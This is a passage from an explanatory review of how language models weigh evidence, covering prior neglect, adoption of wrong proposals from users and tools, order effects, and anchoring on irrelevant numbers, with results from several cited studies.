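| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
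| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Larger models in a family gave more weight to their prior beliefs, but size alone does not determine this weight, since it differs between the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas. It also varies by task. Llama-3.3-70B had a prior weight of 0.64 in arithmetic and 0.17 in logic puzzles. Across 51 combinations of model and domain, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

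A weight below 1 can be appropriate, because a model should discount its initial judgments when they are unreliable. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working, and their initial judgments were often badly overconfident. When a model had a typical wrong answer to a problem, it usually gave that answer more probability than the correct one, by a median factor of about 18 in one model and about 15,000 in another. Noise in the recorded probabilities also flattens the fitted slopes, and Kawada and Kellis found that their measure tracked the model's underlying support for an answer only moderately well.

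Every model gave its prior less weight when a tool proposed the answer than when a user did. In Gemma-4-E4B, the prior weight fell from 0.60 with a user to zero with a tool. This difference is harder to attribute to noise or overconfidence in the starting distribution, because both are the same whoever proposes the answer. An ideal updater would express greater trust in a tool only through φ, leaving the prior weight unchanged. The drop in prior weight is therefore the study's best evidence that prior neglect is a real bias.

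Evidence for a proposed answer also shifts the probability of other answers, so the assumption that it affects only the proposed one is not exactly true. When Kawada and Kellis scored eight candidate values for each problem, the proposed value received only 31 to 60% of the total shift, and the rest went to the truth and to other wrong values near it. This can be sensible, because someone who reports 137 may have got one digit wrong, so the report is also some evidence for 127. The shift to any other single answer was usually several times smaller than the shift to the proposed one, so the law still describes adoption fairly well, but it poorly describes how probability moves among the remaining answers.

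All nine models were also more likely to adopt a proposal when they spread their probability over more answers. The law predicts the opposite, because discounting the prior should strengthen all the rival answers together. Kawada and Kellis attribute the result to problem difficulty, since models both spread their probability most and defer most on problems they cannot solve.

All of these weights come from a single preprint. Measuring them requires access to token probabilities, so the best closed models are untested. The weights also describe how a model responds to a proposed answer, which it can simply copy. When a sentence bears on a question indirectly, the model has to work out what it implies. This may be why Imran and colleagues found under-reaction where Kawada and Kellis found large shifts, and why forecasting models respond weakly to news.

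### Mistakes that the source and the model share

A wrong proposal is most persuasive when the model was already likely to give that answer. To measure this, Kawada and Kellis sampled 48 unaided answers to each problem and identified the model's most frequent wrong answer. They then proposed either that answer or another wrong answer about equally far from the correct one. Either both wrong answers had the correct last digit or neither did.

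Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the matched wrong answers 6% of the time. Both 70-billion-parameter Llamas adopted theirs in 99% of trials and the matched answers in 63 to 66%. The difference was smallest in Qwen3-4B, which adopted wrong answers of either kind more than 90% of the time.

The damage a source does therefore depends on which errors it makes as well as how often it makes them. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time. Gemma-4-31B will repeat the tool's errors on about 0.7% of problems if they resemble the matched answers, but on about 6.5% if they coincide with Gemma's own mistakes. Some of those answers would have been wrong without the tool, so the tool causes less additional harm than the second figure suggests. But it also fails to correct the model on the problems the model gets wrong on its own. A test that replaces the tool's output with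 random numbers would miss most of this risk.

Bayes' rule partly justifies adopting plausible answers more often, since an ideal updater with the same starting distribution would also end up more confident in a proposal it already favoured. But if that updater knew that the source tended to make the same mistakes as it did, it would treat agreement as weaker evidence. The models did not make this adjustment. In most of the models where adoption was not already near 100%, a mistake typical of the model was more persuasive than its measured starting probability could explain. This suggests that the models gave extra weight to their own errors, although noise in the measured starting probability could account for part of the effect.

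### Why the same source can help one model and harm another

Proposing an answer can help a model on problems it would otherwise fail and mislead it on problems it would otherwise solve. Proposing a wrong answer close to the truth raised the models' accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved. The same type of proposal lowered accuracy from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved, and from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved. The improvement on hard problems is difficult to explain unless evidence for a number also favours nearby numbers, contrary to the law's assumption.

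Prior neglect helps to explain why a wrong proposal can harm a strong solver. A strong solver starts out heavily favouring the right answer, so it loses more by underweighting its prior. If a wrong proposal starts at log-odds of −6 and the evidence for it is worth +4, an ideal updater ends at −2 and keeps the right answer. A model that gives its prior a weight of 0.5 ends at +1 and adopts the wrong one. A weak solver's initial log-odds are near zero, so the same underweighting has almost no effect on it.

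Kawada and Kellis turn this into a condition on the source. Let *G* be the model's accuracy without help, *P*₊ its accuracy when the source proposes a correct answer, *P*₋ its accuracy when the source proposes a wrong one, and *r* the probability that the source is right. Consulting the source gives an accuracy of *rP*₊ + (1 − *r*)*P*₋. If correct proposals help more than wrong ones, this exceeds *G* only when

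*r* > (*G* − *P*₋)/(*P*₊ − *P*₋)

Suppose two models both have a *P*₊ of 0.9 and a *P*₋ of 0.2. A model with an unaided accuracy of 0.3 benefits from any source that is right more than 14% of the time, while a model with an unaided accuracy of 0.8 needs one that is right more than 86% of the time. A source that is right 70% of the time brings both models to an accuracy of 0.69, so the weaker model gains 0.39 and the stronger one loses 0.11.

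An ideal updater that knew a source's reliability would never expect to lose accuracy by reading its report, because it could ignore the report. But reading reports from a source that was right 80% of the time and close to right otherwise lowered the tested models' accuracy by up to 21 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 26 for Gemma-4-31B, depending on the problem. Averaged over problems of different difficulty, always consulting this source was still much better than never consulting it. These calculations assume that a model responds the same way regardless of the source's true reliability, which was reasonable because the experiment gave the models no record of past errors. A model that saw a source fail repeatedly might learn to trust it less.

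Kawada and Kellis fitted the law to other kinds of wrong answers and used it to predict the required reliability for near misses. The predictions were within about 0.06 of the measured values for six of the nine models and were off by 0.20 to 0.30 for the other three.

### Checking an answer and using it

Kawada and Kellis tested whether being able to recognise a wrong proposal protects a model from accepting it. They used logic puzzles in which a model must find true-or-false values for 8 to 14 variables that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x1 or x3 or not x6". Finding suitable values is hard, but checking a proposal takes one pass through the list.

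When asked to solve a puzzle, all twelve models adopted wrong proposals, each of which broke at least one clause, in 93 to 100% of trials. When the same models judged a sample of these proposals in separate trials, where they could write out their working, eleven rejected at least 90% and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Yet when solving, the models adopted 93 to 100% of the proposals they had rejected when judging. Qwen3-32B, for example, rejected every wrong proposal in the sample but adopted all of them when solving.

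These numbers overstate how far models act against what they know, because the solving and checking tasks differed in more than the question asked. The solving prompt told the models to give only an answer, and the experimenters had switched off the models' built-in reasoning. When the checking prompt also demanded a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve models could not tell valid proposals from invalid ones better than chance. Much of the gap therefore comes from whether the model could write out its reasoning. The checkers that could do so also saw only invalid proposals, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have had a perfect score. Prompts in the tool condition told the model to solve the puzzle "using the tool", so models adopted the tool's proposals partly because they were following instructions. Instructions cannot explain all of the adoption, because Ministral-3B's adoption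 rate was 99% even when the proposal came from a user.

Allowing models to reason did not always close the gap. In physics and molecular-sequence tasks that allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, ten of the twelve models typically wrote 33 tokens or fewer before answering. Gemma-4-31B wrote much more. On electrical circuits, it adopted 93% of wrong proposals when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, it adopted 45% in the third of trials with the shortest reasoning and 21% in the third with the longest. Models that reason at length by default may therefore show a much smaller gap, at least where they have a reliable way to check.

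The size of the gap also depends on the task. In a genetics task that asked for the genotypes of a family, the models adopted between 18 and 98% of the wrong proposals they had rejected, and Gemma-4-31B gave a valid solution of its own in 80% of such cases. In arithmetic, the models used their own checks but gave them too little weight. When a user proposed a value, the shift towards it rose by 0.23 to 0.57 units for each unit by which the log-odds of the model's verdict favoured it. The rise should be a full unit if the check provides new and well-calibrated information.

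### Evidence from inside the network

Experiments that altered the models' internal activity support the claim that a proposal adds to an existing preference without erasing it. Kawada and Kellis blocked the connections that carry the proposed value to later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's computation. The probability of the model's typical mistake then fell almost to its level without a proposal, whereas blocking randomly chosen connections had almost no effect. The proposal's meaning mattered as well as the number's presence. When the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, the model's acceptance of it fell from 86% to 33%.

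In another experiment, Kawada and Kellis tested whether the models used a simple check based on the fact that the last digit of a product or sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers involved. They could read from the internal activity of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whether a proposed value had the correct last digit, slightly more accurately in Llama. They then strengthened or weakened that signal. Across the range of strengths, Gemma's acceptance of proposed values rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's did not measurably change. Llama had the information needed to reject some wrong answers, but that signal did not affect its answers.

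## Order effects: favouring the earliest or the latest evidence

Suppose a model reads two equally strong witness statements, one pointing to a suspect's guilt and the other to innocence. If who spoke first is irrelevant to the suspect's guilt, the statements should cancel in either order. A model shows primacy if its final belief leans towards the statement it read first, and recency if it leans towards the one it read last. Both violate order invariance. To test for them, an experimenter presents the same evidence in different orders and compares the model's final beliefs. Comparing beliefs partway through doesn't isolate the effect of order, because by then the model has read different evidence in each order.

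Discounting old evidence is sensible when the world may have changed, as with the coin that Gupta and colleagues switched halfway through. Experimenters can rule out this explanation for favouring recent evidence by using evidence about something that stays fixed, such as testimony about a single past event.

Models can also fail to find text in a long context, especially near the middle. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, describe the typical pattern as a U-shaped curve, with higher accuracy for information at either end of the context. A model that misses a passage answers as if the passage were absent, which is a different failure from reading it and giving it too little weight. An order effect between two short documents needs another explanation, because neither document is in the middle of a long context. In longer prompts, an experimenter can check whether the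 model found a passage by asking the model to quote it.

### How discounting the prior produces recency

If a model applies a prior weight below 1 at every step, as in the evidence-integration law of Kawada and Kellis, recency follows. Take a model with a prior weight of 0.5, an evidence weight of 1 and an even start, which means log-odds of 0. It reads a report worth +2 and then one worth −2:

after the first report: 0.5 × 0 + 2 = +2

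after the second report: 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1

The model ends with a probability of 0.27. In the reverse order it ends with log-odds of 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = +1, a probability of 0.73. Each new report halves the effect of all the earlier ones, so after ten reports the earliest has 1/512 of its original weight.

For any prior weight *w* and two messages that shift the log-odds by φ₁ and φ₂, in that order, the result is

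final log-odds = *w*² × initial log-odds + *w*φ₁ + φ₂

Swapping the messages changes the result by (1 − *w*) times the difference between φ₁ and φ₂, with the result favouring whichever message comes last. The formula also implies that messages that agree have too small a combined effect. With a prior weight of 0.5 and even starting odds, two independent reports worth +2 each produce +3, when they should produce +4.

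Kawada and Kellis tested these predictions on 300 arithmetic problems for each of nine open models. The effect of the second message depended on the model's leaning after the first message and hardly at all on its leaning before either message, as the formula assumes. Two messages together moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects, with a shortfall of 39 to 71% of the first message's effect.

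Later messages also counted for more, but this recency effect was weaker than the formula predicts. When one message was stronger than the other by one unit of log-odds, putting it last instead of first raised the final log-odds by 0.08 to 0.44, whereas the prior weights fitted to the same problems imply a rise of 0.47 to 0.91. Something else in these models must partly offset the discounting of earlier messages.

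A prior weight above 1 could produce primacy, but one below 1 cannot, and Kawada and Kellis found no weights above 1. Primacy can also arise if a model gives later evidence less weight once it has begun to form a view. A model with a prior weight of 1 that gives the second report half its proper weight ends at 2 − 1 = +1 in the first order above and at −2 + 1 = −1 in the reverse order, so the earlier report has more influence in both.

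### The order of worked examples

Much of the early evidence came from few-shot prompts, which show a model several solved examples before the question. According to *Order Matters* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. They also found that GPT-3 was biased towards the labels of the last examples. If the final examples were all negative film reviews, for instance, GPT-3 became more likely to call the next review negative. Lu and colleagues reported similar sensitivity to order in 2022.

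Later work confirmed that order matters, but not that the last examples always dominate. *Order Matters* compares the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones, and finds that order is important but finds no arrangement that works well everywhere. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues that ChatGPT favoured labels listed earlier. That finding concerns the list of permitted answers, while the bias that Zhao and colleagues described comes from the labels of solved examples, so both can be true. A change in accuracy does not show whether a model favours earlier or later examples, so experimenters have to check which examples its answers resemble.

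Early examples might also cause lasting errors by suggesting a wrong hypothesis. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) studied a related question by showing a language model 20 points on an unknown curve, one at a time. After each point, they asked the model for the curve's height at 41 places and recorded the probabilities of the tokens in each answer as a measure of confidence. The curves came from six families, including straight lines, bell curves and waves, with ten curves for each combination of family and order.

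For comparison, they gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve and estimates the uncertainty at every part of it. They also used this method to rank the points by how much each would reduce the remaining uncertainty. They presented the points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, and in random order.

The Gaussian process grew steadily more certain and always reached the same final state, whatever order the points came in. The language model's confidence fell and then recovered, and its final predictions could depend on the order. When informative points came first, its confidence reached its lowest point early. When uninformative points came first, the model stayed confident for longer and revised its predictions little during that time.

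Lei and Cooper interpret the fall in confidence as the model revising its initial hypothesis. An unbiased learner could also lose confidence, since someone who has seen five points on a straight line should become less certain about the curve when a sixth lies far from it. The Gaussian process could not react this way because Lei and Cooper fixed its settings in advance, so its uncertainty depended on where the points lay but not on their heights. Uninformative points also give an ideal learner little reason to change its mind. The clearer sign of bias is that the same 20 points could lead to different final predictions. The experiment therefore supports the idea that early examples can delay revision, but it does not show that later examples were unable to change the model's hypothesis.

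Lei and Cooper also inserted a false point that contradicted the rest, either halfway through or one step before the end. Accuracy dropped abruptly in both cases and recovered less after the late insertion. This resembles a recency effect, but only one more point followed the late insertion, so accuracy had little chance to recover.

### Evidence in a criminal trial

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested order effects on realistic prose. They took trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide each into separate items of evidence and rate how strongly each item supported or contradicted guilt. Six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, then received the evidence without the ratings, in three equal instalments, and decided after each whether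 to convict. The prosecution order began with the items most favourable to conviction, and the defence order reversed the sequence.

Conviction rates were higher in the prosecution order for both large and small models, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. The probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models show primacy because they discount later, weaker evidence that conflicts with an earlier commitment.

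Part of this pattern would be expected even without an order effect. When told to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after the first instalment in the prosecution order and in 22% in the defence order. These rates should differ, because the model had seen different evidence in each order at that stage. Only the decisions after the last instalment, when the evidence is the same in both orders, test order invariance.

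The sharp fall is also poor evidence of primacy, since a model that ignored later evidence would not lower its estimate. In some cases the fall would be correct. At the trial of George Gowens in 1800, for example, Ann Griffiths testified that he had knocked her down and taken a banknote, and an officer later testified that she had been too drunk to attend a hearing. A model given the accusation first and the officer's testimony last should lower its estimate of the probability of guilt.

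If the later items supported guilt only weakly, the fall in confidence would be an error, but averaging could explain it. Suppose three items are worth +2, +1 and +0.2. An ideal updater adds them and reaches 2, then 3, then 3.2. A model that averages them reaches 2, then 1.5, then about 1.07, so its confidence falls although every item supports guilt. In the reverse order, its confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to the same 1.07. This model combines evidence badly, but its final confidence does not depend on the order. The higher conviction rates in the prosecution order are therefore better evidence of primacy than the fall is, if the gap remains after the final instalment.

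### One scientific finding in four positions

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* includes a cleaner test. Each prompt gave a biological hypothesis, such as that a particular drug reduces a particular gene's activity in one type of cancer cell, and ten experimental results. One result was strong, relevant support for the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral. The researchers placed the supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth and kept the same neutral results in the same order. They used 256 hypotheses from each of three areas of biology.

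The researchers measure primacy as the model's belief when the important result comes first minus its average belief when the result comes later. They report this difference in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds). The last column below converts each difference into the probability a model would give with the result first if it gave 50% with the result later.

| Model | Difference, in decibans | Equivalent change from 50% |
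|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B trained as a classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, answering at once | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-30B trained to state probabilities, answering at once | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-30B trained to state probabilities, reasoning first | −0.27 | 48.4% |

Four models updated more when the important result came first, but all four are versions of one model, so they are not four independent cases of primacy. Claude Opus 5 slightly favoured later evidence, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. Even the largest difference is small enough to matter mainly for close decisions.

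Reasoning before answering moved the measure about half a deciban towards later evidence, both in the original Qwen3 and in the version trained to state probabilities. In the trained version, this changed a slight primacy effect into a slight recency effect. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts but had the largest position effect, so a model can be accurate on average and still be sensitive to the order of evidence.

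Primacy and recency can also occur together. The version of Qwen3 trained to state probabilities and answer at once gave about as much weight to the important result in last place as in first. A test that compared only those two positions would have shown no bias. The study's measure avoids this problem by averaging over several later positions, but it still hides the full shape of the effect.

### Opposite effects from the same descriptions

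The direction of the bias can change with the question. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose subjects formed better impressions of a person when the favourable traits came first. Hämäläinen created 200 pairs of job candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same six traits, but one description listed the three positive traits first and the other listed the three negative ones first.

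When GPT-4o had to choose one of the two candidates, it chose the one whose positive traits were listed first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose each type equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose, often pointing out that the candidates had the same characteristics.

Hämäläinen then asked the models to rate each candidate from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both candidates the same score. When the scores differed, all three models more often gave the higher score to the candidate whose positive traits came last. GPT-4o favoured that candidate in 23% of pairs and the other in 9.5%. The figures were 59% and 1.5% for Gemini, and 17.5% and 5% for Claude. GPT-4o therefore showed primacy when comparing two candidates and recency when rating them separately, although the traits were the same.

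*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 favoured the first of two competing documents, and that this bias was significantly weaker when the wording varied than when the documents repeated each other word for word. The researchers had suspected that short repeated phrases acted as cues, but removing them strengthened the primacy effect in one condition and did not detectably change it in another. The strongest effect came from a condition without any such cue, in which the model favoured the first document on all 13 test items, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few items. The result still suggests that experiments that build conflicting evidence from a single template may find more primacy than ordinary documents would produce.

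### Why position matters

Most language models use causal attention, in which the computation for each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The first item of evidence can therefore influence how the model processes everything after it, but not the reverse, which gives early text an advantage. Training can give late text an advantage, because the next word in a document often depends most on the words just before it.

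Salvatore and colleagues tested both ideas by training small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns. Some had to repeat the whole list in any order, and others only the last few words, up to seven. Models trained to repeat the whole list recalled nearly every word but tended to start from the beginning. Models trained on the last few words were better at recalling words nearer the end. After training on both tasks, two sizes of GPT-2 recalled the ends of the list better than the middle. A one-billion-parameter Llama model still recalled almost everything, but sometimes started from the beginning and sometimes from the end.

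Recency in this experiment matches the demands of the training task. Primacy needs a further explanation, since repeating the whole list requires every word equally. To look for an explanation, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network to repeat the whole list. A recurrent network, which processes words strictly in sequence, also began with the first words. T5, whose encoder processes the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. This supports the view that one-way processing contributes to primacy, although the networks also differed in other ways.

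In a second experiment, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention sinks, the tendency of many models to direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens even when those tokens carry little meaning. Primacy disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, but recall of the last few words did not change. Attention sinks therefore help to cause primacy in these small models.

All of these results concern recall, and a model can recall every item of evidence and still weigh the items badly. Similarly, a model that starts recalling a list from the first item does not necessarily trust that item most. The same causes may well affect how large models judge evidence, but this is still a hypothesis.

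Differences between the tasks suggest why some produce recency and others primacy. When each message proposes a complete answer, a model can adopt the latest one, so discounting its prior beliefs produces recency. When a model reads a block of findings and must answer at once, the early findings shape how it processes the later ones, which favours primacy. Hämäläinen suggests that the recency in separate ratings comes from training on next-word prediction, which may emphasise nearby words.

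Reasoning may weaken primacy because it lets a model revisit the evidence in its own order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* gives an example in which a model considers whether the drug belumosudil reduces the activity of a gene. The model first discussed two results for belumosudil, the third and sixth in the prompt, and then the less relevant results. It stated its conclusion at least four times before giving a probability. By then, the text closest to its answer was its own summary of the evidence, so the original order probably mattered less.

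## Anchoring on uninformative numbers

Anchoring occurs when an uninformative number pulls an estimate towards itself. A number is uninformative about a quantity if it was just as likely to appear whatever the quantity's true value is. For example, a roulette wheel is no more likely to stop on 65 if African countries make up 40% of the United Nations than if they make up 20%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the estimate unchanged, and any systematic movement towards 65 is a bias.

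Anchoring is a different error from primacy, which includes the lasting influence of early worked examples. Early information deserves some weight, while an anchor deserves none wherever it appears in the prompt.

### When a number is evidence

People usually ask about plausible numbers, so a listener asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords may reasonably guess that the true count is not wildly different. A model that moves its estimate towards 2,500 may be making the same inference. To measure anchoring alone, an experimenter has to tell the model that the number came from a plainly irrelevant source.

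A seller's asking price is a harder case, because sellers know their houses but also want a high price. Suppose similar houses suggest a value of £300,000, and local sellers typically ask 5% more than a house is worth. An asking price of £378,000 implies a value of £360,000. If the two estimates are independent and equally reliable, the best estimate is halfway between them, at £330,000. A buyer who raises their estimate from £300,000 to £330,000 has made no mistake, and one who raises it to £350,000 has over-reacted to real evidence. Either change would be anchoring in the strict sense only if the buyer knew that the seller had picked the price at random.

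*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies anchoring in simulated price negotiations, where it is also hard to separate bias from reasonable updating. An opening offer may reveal what the other side would accept, so some response to it is reasonable. Instructions can also make the two hard to tell apart. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou (2024) tells the model that the hints "may or may not be relevant" and asks for an educated guess based on the information provided, so a model that uses a hint may just be following instructions.

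### The two-step test

Most experiments on models adapt a test that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, which Valencia-Clavijo (2025) describes in *Anchors in the Machine*. People saw a wheel stop on 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. The anchoring index divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

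(45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. In people, anchoring may depend heavily on the comparison question. A comment on the forum post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* cites a large replication that found no effect from numbers that merely appeared in the surroundings.

Anchoring is easy to test in models because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question in hundreds of separate chats, with either anchor or with none. But, as with the cab problem, a model's training data may include the original experiment and its results. The model may also have learned the correct answer, which leaves little uncertainty for an anchor to affect.

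Valencia-Clavijo used the original question only as a check and wrote five others, including one about the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. Each prompt contained a random number, such as where a spinner had stopped, followed by the comparison and a request for an estimate. Each question appeared with the anchors 10 and 65 and with a second pair, also 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% instead of sampling answers, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1 and used them to calculate the average answer. This can detect shifts too small to change the most probable answer.

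The six models were small and old, and the largest was Llama-2-7B. In 58 of the 60 comparisons, the average answer was higher after the high anchor:

| Model | Average shift, in points | Range over ten comparisons | Shift on the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 62.8 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 4.9 |
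| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 9.5 |

The original question produced an above-average shift in four models and a below-average shift in the other two, so familiarity had no consistent effect. However, the replacement questions closely resemble the original, and the study had no condition without an anchor, which makes some results hard to interpret. For example, Llama-2-7B answered the original question with 0.1% on average after seeing 10, and 63% after seeing 65. The gap is large, but 0.1% is not especially close to 10. Small language models also tend to repeat numbers they have just read, which would produce similar shifts without any judgment about the United Nations.

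Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much adding the anchor changed the log-probabilities of the answers, averaged over every combination of the other parts of the prompt. In GPT-Neo-125M, this measure was usually lower for the high anchor, although the model's answers rose. These results are compatible because the measure counts all 101 answers equally. It shows whether an anchor made percentages in general more probable, not whether it shifted probability towards larger ones.

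### Unfamiliar questions

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid memorised answers by having DeepSeek-R1 write new questions. Human reviewers kept questions with checkable answers that models were unlikely to know. Sixty questions used the two-step test, in which the model replied "Higher" or "Lower" before giving an estimate. Another forty began with an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

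The researchers asked each question about 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the difference between the high and low conditions was statistically significant and the anchoring index exceeded 0.4. For a slot-machine question, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the answer without an anchor. The table shows seven of the eleven models:

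| Model | Two-step questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 33% | 5% |

The slot-machine number had little effect on stronger models' estimates, but the comparison question still affected them. The two-step prompts did not say that the comparison number was random, so its effect may partly reflect a reasonable inference that the number was relevant. The slot-machine results are closer to pure anchoring. Neither measure accounts for direction, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchor could also count as anchored.

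### Tracing the effect inside a network

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a test that does record direction. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice items with nine possible values, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence before the question said that a slot machine had shown one of the two anchors. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same token length replaced the number. They also shuffled the options to remove any preference for particular letters or positions.

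On average, low anchors lowered the answer and high anchors raised it in all four models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors shifted the answer by 14% of the range of options and high anchors by 20%. The corresponding shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 6% and 2%. For an item with anchors of 15 and 49 days, a 20% shift would be about seven days.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of items when it had nine options, but on only 2% when it had two. With two options, high anchors lowered its average answer by 42% of the range, so a test using only two options would have suggested that this model does the opposite of anchoring.

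To find which connections carry the anchor's influence, Owusu and colleagues treated each network as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They measured the correct option's score minus the score of the anchor's option, a difference that shrinks as the anchor's option gains on the correct one. They then ranked the edges by how much each one changed between the control and anchored prompts and how strongly that change affected the difference. To test the ranking, they kept the top edges at their control values and set everything else to its values from the anchored prompt. If the top edges carry the effect, this should restore the unanchored result.

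In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of edges restored 92% of the difference for low anchors and nearly all of it for high anchors. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they restored 41% and 86%. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing. Within each model, about two-thirds of the top edges for low anchors were also top edges for high anchors, and edges chosen with one kind of anchor usually worked for the other. Low and high anchors therefore seem to act through mostly the same pathways. Edges transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so a repair designed for one might fail in the other.

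The depth of these pathways varies between models. Huang and colleagues examined ten questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the anchor mattered mainly before the middle layers. Owusu and colleagues also found early pathways in Llama, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers. Owusu and colleagues measured competition between two options, so the pathways might carry a tendency to favour whichever option matches a number in the prompt. That would explain this multiple-choice effect, but not how an anchor of 65 raises an open-ended estimate from 25 to 45.

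### Confidence matters more than accuracy

Owusu and colleagues summarise an earlier 2026 study in which Owusu and Feldman found that a model's susceptibility to anchors depends more on its confidence than on its accuracy. Models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

Arithmetic could produce part of this pattern. Suppose an anchor adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer. If the answer starts at 50%, its probability rises to 73%, but if it starts at 1%, it rises only to 2.7%. The same change in log-odds therefore moves the probability much more when the model is uncertain. An ideal updater would also move further on real evidence when uncertain, but it would not move towards a random number, however uncertain it was.

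A larger model may look less anchored than a smaller one on factual questions because it is surer of the facts, even if it is no better at ignoring irrelevant numbers. Its advantage could disappear on questions where even a strong model should be unsure, such as forecasts or valuations.

### Anchoring in recent models

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found anchoring in all seven models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models answered questions about managerial decisions on a numbered scale, with and without an anchor. The anchor moved the answer by 16% of the scale on average, or about one step on a seven-point scale. The result is based on only five questions, but the effect had the same direction in every model.

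*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models with a design that separates anchoring from trust in a source. Each of 50 factual questions had two anchors, the true value multiplied by 1.5 and the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang attributed the same numbers either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. Only the response to the random version counts as anchoring. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that doubling and halving count equally.

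Random numbers had small average effects on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a preregistered test on Sonnet did not detect anchoring. The anchoring index was 0.04 in gpt-oss-120b. It was 0.95 in Qwen3-8B when the model answered without reasoning, meaning its estimates differed by almost as much as the random numbers did.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that random numbers strongly anchor the 2026 frontier models Jhang tested, or that those models are immune. Jhang excluded GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash from the confirmatory anchoring tests because a screening round showed that they already knew too many of the answers. If confidence protects a model from anchoring, the bias is least likely to appear on questions the model can already answer.

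### What reduces anchoring

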